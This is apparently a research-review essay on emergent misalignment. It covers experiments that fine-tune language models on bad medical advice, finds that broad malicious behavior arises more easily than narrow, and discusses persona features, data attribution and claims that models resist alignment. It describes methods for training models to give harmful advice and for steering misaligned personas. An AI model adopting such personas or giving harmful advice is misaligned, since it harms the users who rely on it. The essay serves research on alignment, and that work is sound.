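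In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025; later version at ICLR 2026) tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. After they added good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad. General misalignment disappeared only when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

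They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss on bad medical advice + λ × (change on other subjects).

The change is the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network can therefore represent the exception, but ordinary training doesn't find it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for such solutions by varying the learning schedule instead, and found no strong runs that behaved better in general at a similar or lower training loss.

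Turner and colleagues then compared the two solutions. They had trained only a small add-on to the model and left its other weights alone, so they could multiply the add-on by different factors and measure the loss on bad medical advice at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so at a smaller size. They also replaced part of each add-on x with noise,

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

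where y is at right angles to x and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution deteriorated faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, it turned into the general one. These results held for all three kinds of add-on they tried, from a single list of numbers to a pair of larger matrices.

With very few examples, however, models learned the narrow solution without a penalty. This happened after repeated training on about four examples with a small add-on, or 15 to 25 with a larger one, though these models gave bad medical advice much less often. This resembles the arithmetic example, in which a list is shorter than a rule until there are enough problems. It also fits the simpler explanation that a larger add-on can memorize more examples.

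### Why the general solution has a lower loss

The general solution had a lower loss even on the medical questions. This is odd because a model that recognized medical questions perfectly could match it. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model recognizes them imperfectly and that log loss penalizes the failures heavily.

Suppose the narrow model recognizes 95 percent of medical questions and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on those and 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.64 bits. A general model that gives every bad answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.51 bits, even though its average probability is lower (0.70 against 0.86). If this is what happens, gradient descent moves toward the general solution because its loss is lower, with no separate preference for simplicity. The researcher offered this idea only as a possibility,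 and a commenter objected that models are very good at telling when a question is medical.

Another commenter pointed out that a model can change its personality without learning any correlation between the question and the answer, but must learn one to make an exception. The model would then learn the general trait first, for the same reason that networks learn averages before correlations. The commenter also noted that GPT-4o was following a short instruction to be subtly misaligned when it wrote the bad advice. A short description did therefore generate the data, although the instruction also asked for the misalignment to be narrow.

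### Simple in itself or already in the model

The size of an add-on measures how far it moves the model from its starting point, so a small add-on shows that a pretrained model needs little change to acquire the general trait. The trait itself may still be complex. Pretraining text contains many villains, and a model that has already learned to imitate them needs only to select that character.

Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed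 such answers.

Their autoencoder has 2.1 million features, so specifying one takes about 21 bits. Restricting the malice to medicine requires a second feature, for a total of about 42 bits, so the general trait has the shorter description. But if pretraining had produced a single feature for people who are reckless only about medicine, the exception would also take about 21 bits. Which description is shorter therefore depends on the features learned in pretraining.

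Other experiments partly support this account. Nadaf studied a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and found a small set of directions in its activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The directions were present before any harmful fine-tuning, but the model had already been trained to follow instructions, so they may not come from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct link to pretraining. They could use a model's activations from either before or after instruction training to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would later become.

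*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates persona features in four open models, and found stories about villains and domination, among other things. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after another model had cleaned them up and added matching questions. Misalignment reached 10.4 percent when the fine-tuning data was new questions and answers that a model wrote based on the same documents, compared with 4.0 percent when they were based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one. The models' pretraining data is undisclosed, so the search used a substitute, and it can't show that such text created the features.

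The best test would change the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) came close to this by comparing four models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI. All four became emergently misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, including one trained on filtered data and one given extra examples of aligned behavior. This counts against the idea that text about dangerous AI is the source of the misalignment, but removing such text would still leave fictional villains in the data.

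A stricter experiment would pretrain a model on two equally common kinds of invented author, one malicious on every subject and the other only on medicine. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced the general trait, greater frequency in pretraining could not be the reason. Until someone runs such an experiment, these fine-tuning results are only indirect evidence about what pretraining absorbs, because fine-tuning can select a trait that the model already represents, while pretraining has to build the representation from text.

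### How general the trait is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model learns a single general trait. They measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning questions in the original model's activations. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Fine-tuning data written as requests for advice also caused more misalignment than data with the same content written as coding tasks.

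They also fine-tuned one model, Olmo, on different harmful datasets. In each resulting model, they found the direction that separates its activations on misaligned answers from those on aligned ones. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3 percent.

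This weakens the simplicity reading, because one short rule that applied everywhere would not fade with distance from the training data or depend so much on format. A rule learned from advice may extend widely to other requests for advice but much less to code. Some of the breadth may also come from damage to the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning makes the characters a model can play less distinct from one another.

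### Drifting back toward pretraining

Good behavior learned in fine-tuning can also be fragile. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this by the relative size of the datasets. They treat a model as a compressor, since prediction and compression are equivalent, and assume that it encodes the pretraining data, the alignment data and any later data as a single pool. It gives each stretch of text the probability

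p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the sizes of the three datasets and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the text's probabilities in each. Ji and colleagues calculate how the average code length for each of the first two datasets changes as a little later data arrives. If the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, the change for the alignment data is about k times as large.

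Their proof assumes that text probabilities follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which they name as the theory's main limitation. The factor k doesn't depend on this assumption. Before the later data arrive, the pooled probabilities minimize the total code length of the first two datasets. At a minimum, a tiny change leaves the total the same, so

n₁ × (change for pretraining) + n₂ × (change for alignment) = 0,

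and the average change must be k times as large for the smaller dataset. The two changes must also have opposite signs. The theorem gives them the same sign, because the proof drops a term as large as those it keeps. Later data therefore don't always erode alignment in this model, but they do if they resemble the pretraining data.

A bigger problem is that pooling ignores the order of training. Suppose 20 percent of 10,000 pretraining answers are safe, along with all 100 alignment answers. Then 2,100 of the 10,100 pooled answers are safe, or about 21 percent, so this compressor would hardly become aligned in the first place. Real models do become aligned, partly because the alignment data come last. The pooled model also only matches frequencies, so it favors pretraining behavior because there is more of it, whether or not that behavior follows a shared rule.

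The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The loss was lower in the first case in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The researchers interpret this as resistance to alignment, but the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

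In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more positive training scored higher before the negative training but lower after it. Scores fell quickly at first and then leveled off, which they interpret as a return to pretraining behavior. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The pattern also appeared when they trained on negative film reviews first, so it is not specific to good behavior.

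A model can return to its old score and still keep some of what it learned. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar comparison of models after opposite training had brought their scores back to the starting level. In one run, the average log-probability per token of the original positive reviews was −3.000 for a model that had never trained on them, −2.893 for one with 128 steps of earlier positive training, and −2.874 for one with 1,024. A pull toward pretraining alone would not produce a difference that grows with the amount of earlier training.
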